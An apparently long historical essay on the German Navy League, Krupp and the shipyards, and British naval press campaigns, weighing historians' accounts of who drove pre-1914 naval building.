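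Tirpitz encouraged the press campaign and pressed Krupp to make Schweinburg resign. He also asked the Berlin police whether Schweinburg was a foreign agent, as rumoured, but they knew of nothing worse than a brawl. Schweinburg resigned on 2 December 1899. In July 1900 Tirpitz's confidant in the League's management admitted that the Naval Office had taken part in the intrigue. Krupp had warned Tirpitz in 1897 that too visible a link with heavy industry would damage the cause, but Tirpitz had not seen why.

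Wolbring notes that during the quarrel the newspapers were outraged that industrialists stood behind the League, but never made an issue of the ministry's part in it. She suggests that many Germans still regarded the state as the guardian of the common good, and saw parties and businessmen as serving only their own interests. If so, the ministry had much more room to influence the League than Krupp did. The Naval Office's file of correspondence with the League begins on 20 December 1899, less than three weeks after Schweinburg left.

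### Members and money

The League counted two kinds of members. Individual members joined and paid for themselves, while affiliated members belonged to a club or other body that had joined as a whole. The well-known figure of a million members includes both.

Wolbring gives both figures for the first two years. For later years, cables from Berlin in New Zealand newspapers give only totals (Rangitikei Advocate, *German Navy League*, 1908; Manawatu Standard, *German Navy League*, 1910; Dominion, *German Navy League*, 1912). The only later source for both figures is a Dutch naval magazine of 1913–14. Its figures are taken here from a web page that reproduces it, *German Naval League asked for more armoured cruisers and flying cruiser squadron* (2017), so they are less reliable than the others.

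| Date | Individual members | Affiliated members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1898 | 14,000 | 64,000 | 78,000 |
| 1899 | 94,000 | 153,000 | 247,000 |
| April 1908 | not given | not given | over 1,000,000 |
| April 1910 | not given | not given | 1,031,339 |
| April 1912 | not given | not given | 1,051,401 |
| 1913 | 337,000 | over 660,000 | over 1,000,000 |

Even counting only its individual members, the Navy League was far larger than the Colonial Society or the Pan-German League. Eley puts the Colonial Society, which campaigned for overseas possessions, at about 40,000 members before 1914, and the Pan-German League, an aggressively nationalist association, at about 20,000. But roughly two-thirds of the Navy League's million members had never joined it personally, so the total is not a direct measure of popular feeling.

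Rapid growth ended after 1908. The 1912 cable gives an increase of 19,417 over the year, which implies a total of 1,031,984 in 1911, only 645 more than in 1910.

Krupp's money was important at the start. He paid a subscription of 2,000 marks a year and gave a further 20,000 marks in 1898. In January 1900, angry at the treatment of Schweinburg, he stopped paying and persuaded other industrialists to do the same. He turned down two later attempts to win him back. The League lost its best-known private donor just as its largest campaign began. In the first months of 1900, speakers gave more than 3,000 lectures and the League handed out over seven million free books and pamphlets. Members' subscriptions presumably covered part of the cost. The government also helped, according to the editors' note to German History in Documents and Images' *German Navy League Postcard* (1902). The cables are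 no guide to the League's wealth, because they put its funds at £1,679,190 in 1910 and £19,072 two years later.

### Keim and the break with Tirpitz

Wolbring thinks the Naval Office largely steered the League after Schweinburg left. Heeringen was less confident. In his memorandum of September 1900, he warned that the League might "go its own way" and stop consulting the News Office, emboldened by successes that he considered mostly his own. In its yearbook, the League claimed the main credit for the new law. To keep the League in line, Heeringen relied on the personal influence of the head of the News Office over its leaders, which was a weak means of controlling an organisation with several hundred thousand members.

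The second Naval Law also left the League without an obvious task. Some of its leaders wanted a broader following, and *Die Ära Tirpitz* describes how, from 1902, they turned it into a decentralised mass association that ran more and more of its own propaganda. August Keim, an army general who was the League's secretary by October 1900, became the radicals' leading figure. The radicals wanted a faster and larger programme than Tirpitz was prepared to defend in public, and justified their attacks on the government by appealing to the good of the nation and the will of the people.

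This was a serious problem for Tirpitz because the Reichstag's trust in him depended on his keeping to a fixed plan. A patriotic association with its own shipbuilding targets made it look as if either the plan was inadequate or the government secretly wanted more ships.

Tirpitz had allies inside the League. Ludwig von Würtzburg, a vice-president and the head of its Bavarian branch, argued in a memorandum of March 1905 that members had no reason to doubt the Naval Office's judgement of what the navy needed. He wrote that the League's attacks on the government only made Tirpitz's position in parliament harder. The Naval Office worked secretly with Würtzburg to bring the moderate regional branches to power.

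Kaiser Wilhelm and Prince Heinrich made the League hard to control, because neither could decide whether he wanted it to be moderate or radical. In 1906 Tirpitz had to threaten resignation to bring Wilhelm back into line. During the Reichstag election of January 1907, Keim turned the League's campaign against the Centre Party as well as the Social Democrats. This infuriated Catholic members, above all in Bavaria, and the quarrel lasted all year. In January 1908, the month of a League congress at Cassel, Tirpitz forced out the radical leadership. Grand Admiral Hans von Koester became president, and the League again supported the ministry's line.

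The settlement changed the leadership without breaking up the organisation. Total membership was above a million that April and slightly higher two years later. If members had joined mainly for Keim's programme, many would probably have left with him, although affiliated members could still be counted without having chosen to stay.

### A tool of the ministry or a movement of its own?

Eley traces the view of the League as an instrument of manipulation back to Kehr. On this view, ministers and industrialists created a patriotic movement to make their own plans look like a popular demand. Good evidence from the early years supports this. Heeringen proposed such a deception in 1896, and the League's first board consisted largely of industrialists.

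According to Diziol, Eley himself first meant to present the League as an example of social imperialism, but he changed his mind after reading the sources. He came to think that the theory overstated the unity of the ruling elites and the foresight of Tirpitz and Bernhard von Bülow, chancellor from 1900. In his account, middle-class activists pushed the League's founders aside in 1900. They were dissatisfied with the old parties, which local notables still ran and which failed to absorb their energy. In the League they built a "national opposition" that attacked the government from the right. Agitation for the fleet could therefore disrupt the alliance of industrialists and landowners as easily as hold it together.

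The crisis of 1905 to 1908 supports Eley. If Tirpitz had controlled the League, he would not have needed to conspire with one of its factions or threaten the Kaiser with resignation over it. He also spent three years trying to get rid of the radicals, so he evidently thought they did him more harm than good, even though they may have helped him, as someone who believes in manipulation might argue, by making his own bills look modest.

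Still, Eley thought that a fairly small group of activists was the real force behind this independent movement, and that most ordinary members took little active interest unless the League offered them films or trips to see the fleet. The activists also had less freedom than their rhetoric suggested. The League had a royal patron, and naval officers could belong to it because the Kaiser had given permission in 1898. Because the League claimed to speak for Kaiser and nation, it would have found it hard to defy the court once the Kaiser had made up his mind.

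Diziol draws attention to the League's ordinary members rather than its leaders. In June 1912 Karl Ebert, an office manager at an electrical firm and secretary of the League in Middle Franconia, travelled about 90 kilometres from Nuremberg to the village of Weiltingen. The local members, most of whom had probably never seen a warship, questioned him at the inn until after midnight. The meeting required no organising from Berlin. In his preface to Diziol's book, Rainer Hering says that ordinary members helped to shape the League's message, rather than simply having it imposed on them by politicians, businessmen and officers.

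Historians disagree partly because they used different records. Those of the League's Berlin headquarters have disappeared. Schilling worked mainly from government and Reichstag papers, and Wilhelm Deist, another historian of the League, from those of the naval authorities, so both saw the League largely through the eyes of officials who wanted to manage it. Eley used some of the League's own papers and Diziol many regional ones, and they found more initiative from below.

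The German Navy League began as a front for the Naval Office, and Krupp's agent managed it. From 1902 the Naval Office lost control of the League. From 1908 the League was a mass association led by an admiral who cooperated with Tirpitz.

### Did the League change the Naval Laws?

The ministry and the League campaigned together for the 1900 navy bill, and the effort was enormous, so the campaign is a useful measure of propaganda's influence on the Reichstag. The deputies still struck thirteen cruisers from the bill, though propaganda may have helped the rest pass.

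Keim's League cannot have put the six large cruisers into the 1906 amendment, because the Naval Office had wanted them since 1900, before the radicals were in charge. Heeringen wrote in his memorandum that the expansion of the fleet overseas should run through the office's press work "like a red thread" and prepare the ground for the next campaign, subject to Tirpitz's instructions. The office had thus chosen both the ships and the argument for them nearly six years in advance. The League called for a larger increase but did not get it.

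It is harder to say whether the agitation made the amendment easier to pass. Years of talk about naval weakness may have weakened some deputies' opposition. Würtzburg believed at the time that the agitation was having the opposite effect, though he opposed the radicals and so had good reason to say this.

The 1908 amendment, which provided for four ships a year, leaves more room for doubt. The League wrote in its magazine in January 1908 that the bill had greatly disappointed national circles, and it quoted the Kaiser's Hamburg speech against his own minister. This shows that Tirpitz did not adopt the League's programme. But he may have asked for more than he otherwise would have, either to quieten his critics or because their agitation convinced him that the Reichstag would pay. Only a comparison of the final bill with his plans from before the agitation could settle the matter. It seems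 unlikely that the League helped the bill pass that winter, when it was denouncing the proposal and losing its leaders.

By 1912 the League was again a reliable helper to the ministry. It was sending weekly material to 1,600 newspapers, according to the Dominion's cable, about the number the Kaiser had claimed for the News Office in 1897. Because the League followed the ministry's line, it could publicise the last amendment but was unlikely to be the source of the three extra battleships. Cooperation also brought it little influence over what came next. At the League's 1913 meeting in Bremen, Koester repeated its demand for more large cruisers and asked for a fast cruiser squadron, but the Reichstag passed no further Naval Law before the war.

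## Did Krupp and the German shipyards drive the building programme?

The firms that built the German fleet had a more direct interest in its size than any member of the Navy League, and many Germans suspected that the League was speaking for the firms. How far they could act on that interest depended on what they sold. The Imperial Naval Office was the only German customer for battleships, so a firm could make demands only if the ministry could not buy elsewhere. The ministry had to buy armour plate and heavy guns from Krupp and one allied company, but for hulls and engines it could choose among several shipyards that badly wanted the work.

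### Krupp's hold on armour and guns

Krupp's ally in the armour market was the Dillingen steelworks on the Saar. In *Grundprobleme des Verhältnisses von Staat, Militär und Rüstungsindustrie in Deutschland, 1871–1933*, a survey of relations between the German state, its armed forces and the arms industry, Epkenhans writes that armour and guns made up almost 60 per cent of the cost of a ship. Weir finds that the first instalment for the guns of the dreadnought Kaiserin came to more than 7.9 million marks, or 17 per cent of the ship's price.

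Few companies wanted to challenge this monopoly, because a newcomer had to build expensive plant without knowing how much the navy would order. The state could have built its own works, but a 1913 estimate put the cost at 35 million marks for an armour plant and 100 million for a gun factory. Together they would have cost nearly as much as three ships like the Kaiserin.

Tirpitz's haste also protected Krupp from competition. In 1899 Schichau, a shipbuilder with yards at Elbing and Danzig, offered to start making naval guns if the navy would help with money and technical advice. The Imperial Naval Office turned the offer down because, as Epkenhans explains, Tirpitz wanted his ships as soon as possible and feared that an inexperienced supplier would delay them.

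### The fight over armour prices

The quarrel over Krupp's prices became public at the end of 1899. In February 1900, while the Reichstag was considering the second Naval Law, liberal newspapers accused Krupp and Dillingen of making 176 million marks in profit from state armour contracts. Weir believes that most of these stories came from the ministry's own News Office. There was little in them about Dillingen, since Tirpitz expected it to follow if Krupp lowered its price. In the Reichstag's budget commission, Tirpitz passed on Krupp's explanation that technology, wages and overheads all cost more than before. But he also supported the deputies calling for new competitors.

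When the Imperial Treasury asked Friedrich Alfred Krupp to reconsider, he replied that the firm was his and that he would charge what he liked. He also hinted that he might close the armour plant, which Weir takes for a bluff. In May 1900 he told Kaiser Wilhelm at Wiesbaden that he would turn the armour business into a joint-stock company if the pressure continued. This was a real threat, because such a company would have had to put its shareholders first, whereas the Krupps believed they were also serving the state. Wilhelm was disturbed and urged Tirpitz to calm things down.

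Tirpitz and Krupp compromised in 1901. Tirpitz offered a contract for a fixed quantity of armour over several years, and Krupp cut its average price by 18 per cent, from 2,320 to 1,900 marks a ton. Tirpitz had also offered Krupp's shipyard at Kiel, the Germaniawerft, the prospect of a battleship order if the lower price covered plates the navy had already ordered. His officials calculated that this saved about 1.5 million marks in 1901, when a new battleship cost about 24 million.

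During the dispute, newspapers claimed that Krupp sold armour in the United States for 400 marks a ton less than at home. Krupp's directors said the difference was only 222 marks. Weir accepts that the firm charged Americans less, but Epkenhans calls this a legend. He says Krupp had no prospect of selling plate to the American navy and instead licensed its patents abroad, which brought in an average of about a million marks a year until 1910. On his account, American steelmakers charged their own navy the lower price. That price still helped Tirpitz, because it showed that someone could make such plate more cheaply.

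American competition did more to bring the price down after 1901. The Midvale company's price fell as low as 1,450 marks a ton in 1906. That November the Imperial Naval Office asked Midvale for samples to test and offered to support the German steelmaker Thyssen if it would start making armour. The table combines Epkenhans's prices for the 1901 settlement with Weir's for later years.

| Date | Krupp and Dillingen's price, marks per ton | Fall since before the settlement |
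|---|---|---|
| Before the 1901 settlement | 2,320 | – |
| 1901 | 1,900 | 18% |
| Late 1906 | 1,750 | 25% |
| May 1907 | 1,680 | 28% |
| June 1907 | 1,630 | 30% |
| August 1907 | 1,600 | 31% |
| Early 1909 | 1,550 | 33% |

Thyssen never supplied the navy with armour. By January 1910 it was asking for at least a third of all naval armour contracts for ten years. It would charge a low price until 1915, but after that it wanted to be free to charge as much as Krupp. Three of Tirpitz's senior officials advised him to stay with Krupp and Dillingen, which could deliver at once and were offering better terms than ever. Weir blames Thyssen's demands for the failure of the talks. Epkenhans stresses the technical problems that Thyssen's first tests revealed, after which the firm abandoned the plan in 1911. The two explanations are compatible, since a firm that doubted its ability to make good plate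 would want a long guarantee.

Krupp made large profits from the navy even at the reduced prices. Epkenhans puts its average gross profit before 1914 at about 60 per cent on armour and 30 per cent on guns. These figures are well below the 100 per cent or more that critics often assumed, and they do not account for the 28 million marks Krupp had to invest in its plant to meet the demands of the 1906 and 1908 amendments. The Centre deputy Matthias Erzberger, who had criticised the firm for years, concluded in 1914 that its prices for naval guns were fair.

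Krupp's behaviour in 1900 suggests that it cared more about the price of its armour than about the size of the fleet, although high profits gave it good reason to want more ships. Expensive armour made every battleship harder to pay for, yet Krupp refused to lower its price while the Reichstag was deciding whether to double the battle fleet. Krupp may have assumed that the law would pass, but a firm whose main aim was a larger fleet would still have had good reason to be more flexible on price.

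### How much Krupp and the steelmakers needed the fleet

Krupp was never purely an arms company. It also made large amounts of steel for civilian customers, and arms rarely accounted for more than 40 per cent of its sales. They only just reached that level in 1914, at the height of the arms race, when the firm's arms workshops employed 16,300 of its 82,500 workers, or 20 per cent.

The fleet changed where Krupp sold its weapons. Before 1900 the firm exported nearly 80 per cent of the war material it made, and its orders rose and fell with foreign governments' plans. After the Naval Laws, according to Epkenhans, naval guns overtook exports as the largest part of its arms sales. Krupp could have survived without the battle fleet, but the laws made the German navy a large and fairly predictable customer.

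The rest of the steel industry had much less at stake. In 1910 German shipbuilding, including merchant ships, used only about 4 per cent of the country's steel, while in Britain the share was almost 30 per cent. In the 1880s some large Ruhr steelmakers had refused to supply material for ships because the orders were too small to justify converting their plant. This is hard to reconcile with Kehr's bargain over steel and grain, because the industry as a whole had enough work without battleships, even though individual firms had strong reasons to want them.

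### How the shipyards came to depend on the navy

The shipyards had more reason than the steelworks to care about the number of ships, largely because of Tirpitz. Early in 1899 he told Hamburg's representative in the Bundesrat that German yards should build a third more ships than the country needed, so that they could sell the surplus to Scandinavia, Russia and parts of Asia. This would have required the yards to expand their capacity by two-thirds. Tirpitz visited them, placed encouraging articles in the press and helped them look for foreign orders. In June 1899 he set up a commission to find out how they could build more, especially for the navy.

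The owners were easily persuaded. In February 1900 Carl Laeisz, a shipowner who chaired the supervisory board of the Hamburg yard Blohm & Voss, said openly that naval work would keep the yard steadily employed whatever happened to trade.

The yards grew fast. Between 1900 and 1913 the industry's share capital rose from 59 to 114 million marks, and the number of workers at private yards from 42,000 to 72,500. Between 1899 and 1913 the number of slips (sloping berths on which yards build hulls) longer than 100 metres rose from 43 to 84, and the number longer than 200 metres from three to 20. In 1905 Vulcan of Stettin began building a second yard, in Hamburg, at a cost of 30 million marks.

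Demand did not keep up with the expansion of the German yards. World trade slackened after 1900, and German shipowners kept placing about a quarter of their orders with cheaper British yards. Exports fell from 15.2 per cent of German merchant shipbuilding in 1898 to 5.2 per cent in 1905. In 1904 the directors of Blohm & Voss told their board that German yards had expanded far beyond what was needed. That year the ministry's yearbook, *Nauticus*, was still urging the yards to become efficient enough to win a much larger share of the world market.

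Naval orders filled part of the gap. Between 1900 and 1905 a ton of warship was worth 728.6 marks on average, about two and a half times the 286.8 marks for a ton of merchant ship. Warships made up 14 per cent of the tonnage that German yards delivered in those years, but 29 per cent of the value. In March 1905 Blohm & Voss's directors reported that the navy also paid better prices than shipowners, judged the work more expertly and paid for any extras it asked for.

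The Imperial Naval Office compiled the value of the ships that the large yards delivered between 1900 and 1905. Its figures include warships for foreign navies, and the table combines Schichau's two yards.

| Yard | Merchant ships, million marks | Warships, million marks | Warships as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schichau (Elbing and Danzig) | 22.4 | 72.7 | 76% |
| AG Weser (Bremen) | 8.3 | 23.2 | 74% |
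| Howaldtswerke (Kiel) | 21.8 | 9.8 | 31% |
| Blohm & Voss (Hamburg) | 74.3 | 25.9 | 26% |

Even yards that built mostly merchant ships needed naval orders when trade collapsed. A new slump began in 1907, and Blohm & Voss won no merchant ship orders in the 1907–08 business year. Repairs and work on two cruisers kept it going. Weser's shareholders had to pay in another 40 per cent of the face value of their shares. Howaldtswerke escaped collapse only because Eduard von Capelle, one of Tirpitz's closest colleagues, personally assured a banker in June 1908 that the yard had a good chance of a capital ship order.

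In July 1909 Tirpitz wrote to the head of the Kaiser's naval cabinet that the navy alone could not provide enough work for so many giant yards. He blamed the owners for speculating on more orders than they were likely to get. The owners had done so, but Tirpitz had spent years telling them that their industry had a great future.

### One buyer and six yards

The German navy had the bargaining advantage of a monopsony, a market with only one buyer, when it bought capital ships. German yards won few large orders from foreign navies and could not sell an unwanted battleship to anyone else. The navy's advantage was greatest when orders for merchant ships were scarce.

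The Imperial Naval Office usually asked only approved yards to bid, and the lowest bid won. But it reserved the right to place an order without competition, for example to keep a yard in practice or to support industry in eastern Germany. In 1898 Krupp's directors were astonished when their Germaniawerft submitted the lowest bid for a battleship and still lost to Blohm & Voss. The navy wanted to keep Blohm & Voss's floating dock and repair shops available for war.

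The contracts also favoured the ministry. According to Weir, it kept a list of approved suppliers, stationed inspectors at the yards and deducted money for late delivery. It limited a yard's profit on approved extra work to 15 per cent. It could also threaten to build ships in its own dockyards, which helped to bring prices down even though those dockyards were generally more expensive than the private yards.

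Tirpitz's most effective step was to add bidders. At first, only four private yards had permission to build capital ships. He admitted Weser in 1904 and Howaldtswerke in 1908, when merchant orders were dwindling. Rescuing Howaldtswerke saved jobs and gave the navy a competitor desperate for work to use against the other five yards.

The yards undercut each other so fiercely that even the ministry was surprised. In 1909 Vulcan publicly called Weser's price for a warship ruinous, and a year later Vulcan itself bid below that price. Weser's director complained that Howaldtswerke had no experience of the late stages of building a large warship, when countless demands and fittings for an almost finished hull raised costs unexpectedly.

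Epkenhans finds that yards made profits of 4 to 18 per cent on battleships from 1898 to 1906, but often lost money after that. The Germaniawerft lost 700,000 marks on the battleship Prinzregent Luitpold, and Blohm & Voss lost 2.2 million on the battle cruisers Seydlitz and Derfflinger. Smaller craft paid better. The Germaniawerft earned 2 to 17 per cent on torpedo boats, for which only three yards competed.

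Dividends fell too, although merchant business also affected them. Shipbuilding companies paid an average of 10.97 per cent in 1901, 6.35 per cent in 1906 and 3.53 per cent in 1909. By 1912 the average had recovered to 5.12 per cent, but Blohm & Voss was the only warship yard still paying a dividend. The large yards were losing money on giant passenger liners as well as warships, and wages and material prices were rising.

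The yards could protect themselves from competition by agreeing on prices. The navy would then face a single seller, as it already did for armour. Tirpitz had feared such a coalition from the beginning, but old rivalries kept the yards apart for years. From the end of 1911 more of them called for an agreement. In 1913 the ministry gave Howaldtswerke another capital ship order, partly to save it from collapse and partly in the hope of breaking up the planned cartel. After long negotiations and several setbacks, the yards finally formed a cartel, but by then they had spent years building warships below cost.

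The yards' lack of work also helps to explain why they built so much more slowly than British ones. When the Kaiser pressed for faster construction in February 1911, Tirpitz answered that British yards had plenty of orders and wanted to clear their slips for the next ship, while many German slips stood empty. To build faster, he would have had to guarantee each yard enough orders to keep it busy. The programme could support only three yards that way, and the other three would have had to give up. He preferred to spread the work and accept slower construction.

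### Asking for a faster tempo, and asking for orders

The yards made one clear attempt to change the size of the programme. In 1905 and 1906, with dividends falling, they joined the nationalists who wanted Germany to begin more than three capital ships a year. Hermann Blohm of Blohm & Voss wrote about it to the naval writer Count Reventlow. The attempt failed, and the 1906 amendment kept the rate at three a year.

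The 1908 amendment raised the building tempo to four ships a year at a more convenient moment for the shipyards, but there is no sign that their worries determined the new tempo. German yards delivered more merchant tonnage in 1907 than in 1904, and the worst of the slump came after the Reichstag had voted. The yards were already complaining about prices in 1907, so the ministry may have known about their worries.

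The yards lobbied mostly to win the next ship for themselves, and several hired retired admirals to help. Baron von Bodenhausen, a former admiral, represented Blohm & Voss in Berlin and tried without success from 1911 to 1914 to win it a naval order. At the end of 1913 the yard was considering giving up warship building.

Admiral Hunold von Ahlefeld, who had been one of Tirpitz's closest companions in the navy, became a director of Weser. Tirpitz turned down his requests as often as anyone else's. In 1910, however, the head of the ministry's construction department, who was worried about the yard's survival, told Ahlefeld what Weser's competitors had bid in confidence. Weser won an order for a small cruiser, but only after matching the lowest price, so the information did not get the yard a higher price.

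Politicians had no more success. The National Liberal deputy Hermann Paasche had attacked Krupp's armour prices in the budget commission in 1900. By 1911 he chaired Howaldtswerke's supervisory board, and he asked Tirpitz to give the yard a larger order. Tirpitz replied that the yard would have to find private or foreign customers, since it could not live on naval work alone while the navy was building fewer ships.

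Warnings about unemployment worked better. In 1903 the governor of Pomerania asked the chancellor to help Vulcan avoid dismissals. In 1908 the director of the imperial dockyard at Danzig warned that mass dismissals at Schichau might unsettle his own workers, and the ministry promised Schichau a battleship before the Reichstag had voted the money. That ship was already part of the programme, so the warning affected the timing of Schichau's contract but not the size of the fleet.

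The yards could also appeal to the Kaiser over Tirpitz's head. In 1911 Tirpitz wanted competing bids for the battle cruiser Derfflinger, because Blohm & Voss had built so many of these ships that it was asking high prices and might gain a technical monopoly. Wilhelm, possibly at the yard's urging, ordered him to give the ship to Blohm & Voss, citing its proven work and the money it had already spent on preparations.

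The Derfflinger contract is the clearest case of the Kaiser overruling the ministry on a yard's behalf, but it brought the yard little benefit. The yard lost 2.2 million marks on the Derfflinger and one other ship, and Tirpitz gave the next battle cruiser, the Lützow, to Schichau. The Kaiser only decided who would build a ship that the navy already intended to order, so his intervention did not enlarge the programme.

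The distribution of orders suggests that the ministry kept control. Weir lists the capital ships built from 1909 onwards, of which the navy completed 17. Blohm & Voss built four of these, Schichau three, and Vulcan, Howaldtswerke and Krupp's Germaniawerft two each. Weser built one, and the imperial dockyards built the other three. All six private yards got work, and Krupp's yard built no more of the ships than the nearly bankrupt Howaldtswerke.

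### The Krupp bribery scandal of 1913

In the spring of 1913 Karl Liebknecht, a deputy on the left of the Social Democratic Party, told the Reichstag that Krupp had been bribing officials. He said an agent of the firm had given money and other favours to people in the War Ministry and the Imperial Naval Office in return for details of competitors' bids, so that Krupp could undercut them. Krupp did not dispute the substance of the accusation.

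Gustav Krupp von Bohlen und Halbach, who had run the firm since 1909, was furious with the government and the middle-class parties. He wrote that they should have taken Krupp's side and denied its enemies an easy triumph, even if everything the Social Democrats said were true. In October Tirpitz assured him of his complete confidence, writing that Krupp and the navy "belong together historically" and that the navy could hardly have developed as it had without the firm.

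The government appointed a commission in April to examine relations between the armed forces and industry. In June the Reichstag asked the government to place orders with state factories where possible. The army and navy did not want this, because they would have had to pay for new workshops and might have lost their suppliers' expertise. The ministries and the arms firms also feared that the commission would lead to parliamentary control over armaments, and they tried to restrict its membership and task. The commission had not finished its work when war broke out. Epkenhans notes that the Krupp employees and the officials involved got off lightly.

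The scandal confirmed that Krupp was willing to corrupt public servants. It is weaker evidence that the firm controlled armaments policy, because the agent was buying information about competitors' prices, which helps a firm win a contract that the state has already decided to award. Such information would have been of little use in selling armour, where the navy had no other supplier.

### Who was in command?

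Critics of the arms trade before 1914 blamed firms such as Krupp for the arms race. They called these firms "merchants of death" and accused them of putting profit before the nation, since they sold weapons to countries that Germany might later have to fight. Some in the navy also thought Tirpitz had been too close to industry. In September 1918 Vice Admiral Paul Behncke wrote in his diary that people said Tirpitz had been "in the hands of big industry". Behncke thought Tirpitz had perhaps visited Krupp and other magnates too often, because "they do nothing for nothing". Behncke had a reason to resent industrialists, since their pressure had just lost him Tirpitz's old post.

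Epkenhans argues that Krupp and the shipyards did not drive the building programme. He finds that the navy planned its programmes independently of private firms and the associations that campaigned for them, and used their pressure only when it needed votes or publicity. Lobbying, retired officers and appeals to the Kaiser did not usually change who received a contract. His argument is strongest for the shipyards, which would hardly have built battleships at a loss if they had controlled the programme.

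Weir also sees the navy as in control, except in its dealings with Krupp and Dillingen, but he gives industry a larger role in sustaining the programme. He argues that after 1900, profits from the fleet made industry one of the strongest influences encouraging Tirpitz to continue. This argument fits Krupp better than the shipyards, whose profits on capital ships had largely disappeared by 1909.

Both historians depend heavily on the navy's files and Krupp's archive. The Second World War destroyed the records of most of the other firms and yards, although some of Blohm & Voss's survive. Letters asking for orders and the ministry's refusals are therefore easier to find than records of informal conversations between directors and ministers. The surviving papers may make the ministry look more independent than it was.

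The building tempo supports Epkenhans and Weir, and this evidence does not depend on private conversations. The tempo fell from four capital ships a year to two in 1912, as the 1908 amendment had laid down, although five of the six warship yards were by then paying no dividend. Tirpitz and the yards both wanted a third ship each year, but the chancellor and the Treasury resisted the expense, and that year's amendment added only three battleships. The yards most needed orders at this point, so their failure to get a third ship each year suggests that they could not force the government to build more.

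Tirpitz considered ordering extra ships to rescue the private shipyards. In April 1910, after repeated appeals from Vulcan, he drew up a list of ways to help. He promised to press German shipowners to buy at home, to support the yards' search for foreign orders and to give less work to the imperial dockyards. None of this could achieve much, because he had little influence over other customers and the private yards were already building nearly 90 per cent of the navy's ships. Only a faster programme would have filled the slips, and he ruled that out because it would have alarmed Britain and cost money the government did not have.

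He was still unwilling to let a large yard fail. A bankruptcy would have caused a public outcry and led people to question his long-standing claim that the fleet helped German shipping and trade. It would also have left him with fewer bidders. The yards' need for work therefore gave him a reason to keep to the existing programme, and was one of his lesser reasons for rejecting the naval holiday in 1913 and 1914.

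## What did British press campaigns and navy leagues achieve?

Tirpitz could draft a fleet law and then organise the public campaign for it, but British admirals had no press bureau. In the 1880s they served under ministers who mostly wanted to spend less, so officers who wanted more ships turned to newspapers and businessmen, often without telling the ministers. They did this on a large scale in 1884, 1888 and 1893, and each time the government ended up announcing a big building programme. They were worried about France, and later Russia as well, and gave little thought to Germany.

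O'Shea (2017), in *The Anatomy of Panic*, argues that this agitation made Britain's rapid naval expansion possible by overcoming the politicians who wanted to limit spending. He has good evidence, but the agitation worked differently each time.

### "The Truth about the Navy", 1884

In January 1884 William Gladstone, the Liberal prime minister, got his Cabinet to cut about £2 million from the army and navy estimates. Critics of the navy's condition were already active but had little effect. Admiral Sir Thomas Symonds wrote to the newspapers so regularly that the Admiralty's spokesman in the Commons could dismiss him as a man "in the habit of writing letters".

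That summer H. O. Arnold-Forster, whose own articles on naval weakness had attracted little notice, took his case to William T. Stead, editor of the *Pall Mall Gazette*, a London evening paper with Radical Liberal readers. Stead checked the story with insiders, including Admiral Sir Astley Cooper Key, who as First Naval Lord was the senior officer on the Admiralty's board, and Captain John Fisher, then at the navy's gunnery school. Fisher probably acted at the prompting of his superior at Portsmouth, Admiral Sir Geoffrey Phipps Hornby. Reginald Brett, a well-connected politician, knew the findings of the Carnarvon Commission, an inquiry into imperial defence whose reports the government had kept secret.

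On 15 September, Stead's *What is the Truth about the Navy?* warned that "the scramble for the world" had begun and that Britain's possessions were safe only if its fleet was incontestably superior. It also put twelve questions to the Admiralty. Three days later, his *A Startling Revelation* introduced five pages of answers signed "One Who Knows the Facts". The anonymous writer accepted that Britain led in first-class ironclads, the armoured battleships of the day, but complained of obsolete heavy guns and too few smaller ironclads, fast cruisers and torpedo boats. He wanted an extra £1 million a year for shipbuilding. Later articles drew on the secret commission to demand better defences for the coaling stations where British ships refuelled overseas.

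Specialist magazines had printed most of this before, but Stead brought it to the government's own supporters. They had assumed that the fleet was supreme, and they could not dismiss a Liberal newspaper's charges as a Conservative manoeuvre. Some Liberals disliked his manner. A writer in *The Spectator* complained that month that the *Pall Mall Gazette* spoiled its discoveries by "screaming so loud over them".

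Lord Northbrook, the First Lord, was in Egypt when the articles appeared. Earlier that year he had said he would find it hard to decide how to spend three or four million pounds on large ironclads, and his critics quoted this as proof of complacency. By late November the Cabinet was considering £10.7 million for the army and navy together over five years. Gladstone struck out about half. On 2 December the government asked for roughly £3 million for ships, £1.5 million for naval guns and £1 million for coaling stations. The money would pay for four first-class ironclads, five armoured cruisers, thirty torpedo boats and some other small craft. Over five years the shipbuilding money averaged £600,000 a year, three-fifths of what Stead's anonymous writer had wanted.

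In this case a press campaign obtained ships that ministers had not meant to build, although there were other reasons to spend more. The expedition to rescue General Gordon from Khartoum had started late, which made the government look careless about defence. France was expanding in Asia, and a slump in the shipyards had made ships cheap. Cooper Key also advised in October that Britain could not keep its naval supremacy on the existing budget, but he had evidently failed to persuade Gladstone in January. Gladstone's private secretary, Edward Hamilton, had no doubt that the press had made the difference. He wrote that the programme, if the navy really needed it, was "a surrender to the scare got up in the Pall Mall Gazette". A speaker in Hansard's *Review of the last six years expenditure* also recalled that the government had acted "under popular pressure".

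It is less clear that Britain needed them. In 1883 the government had counted ten first-class British battleships against three French. A Conservative MP, Captain George Price, redefined the class around heavier guns and thicker armour, and counted ten British against eighteen French. By Symonds's count, the two battle fleets were almost equal. O'Shea reports that the naval historians John Beeler and Roger Parkinson think the alarmists exaggerated French strength, partly by including old wooden-hulled ships. O'Shea finds the criticism about wooden hulls unfair, because people at the time judged such ships by their guns and armour. The public could not tell which count was right, and it was easier to believe an officer than a minister defending his budget.

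### The officers and the City, 1888–89

The effect wore off quickly, and annual spending on new ships fell from £3.6 million in 1885–86 to £2.5 million in 1888–89, by which time the Conservatives were in office. In January 1888 Captain Lord Charles Beresford, an MP, resigned from the Admiralty's board over a cut in the pay of its new intelligence department. He then took his complaints to the public, which a serving officer could hardly have done while on the board.

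This time officers spoke under their own names, and Hornby was the most respected of them. They looked for allies in the City, London's financial district, where some people still needed persuading. One captain told Hornby that when he warned some City men about the danger to trade, they had smiled on him "with pity as a pestilent Sailor".

On 10 May 1888 Beresford, Hornby and a group of businessmen published a notice in *The Times*. According to the historian Peter Keeling, they headed it "strictly non-political" and announced that the navy was inadequate and the country unprepared for war. On 28 May Hornby told the London Chamber of Commerce that the navy needed 186 cruisers, a figure he based on the number of ships Britain had used to protect its trade against Napoleon. The navy had 42, so he said it should build 144 more, at a cost of £33.5 million.

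In October Beresford begged Hornby not to ask for 30 ironclads and 250 cruisers, because he thought such figures would frighten people off. He argued that if the navy was the nation's insurance, voters might decide the premium was too high and go without. Hornby called him "a politician and a trimmer". In December Beresford proposed to the Commons a smaller programme of 70 ships for just over £20 million.

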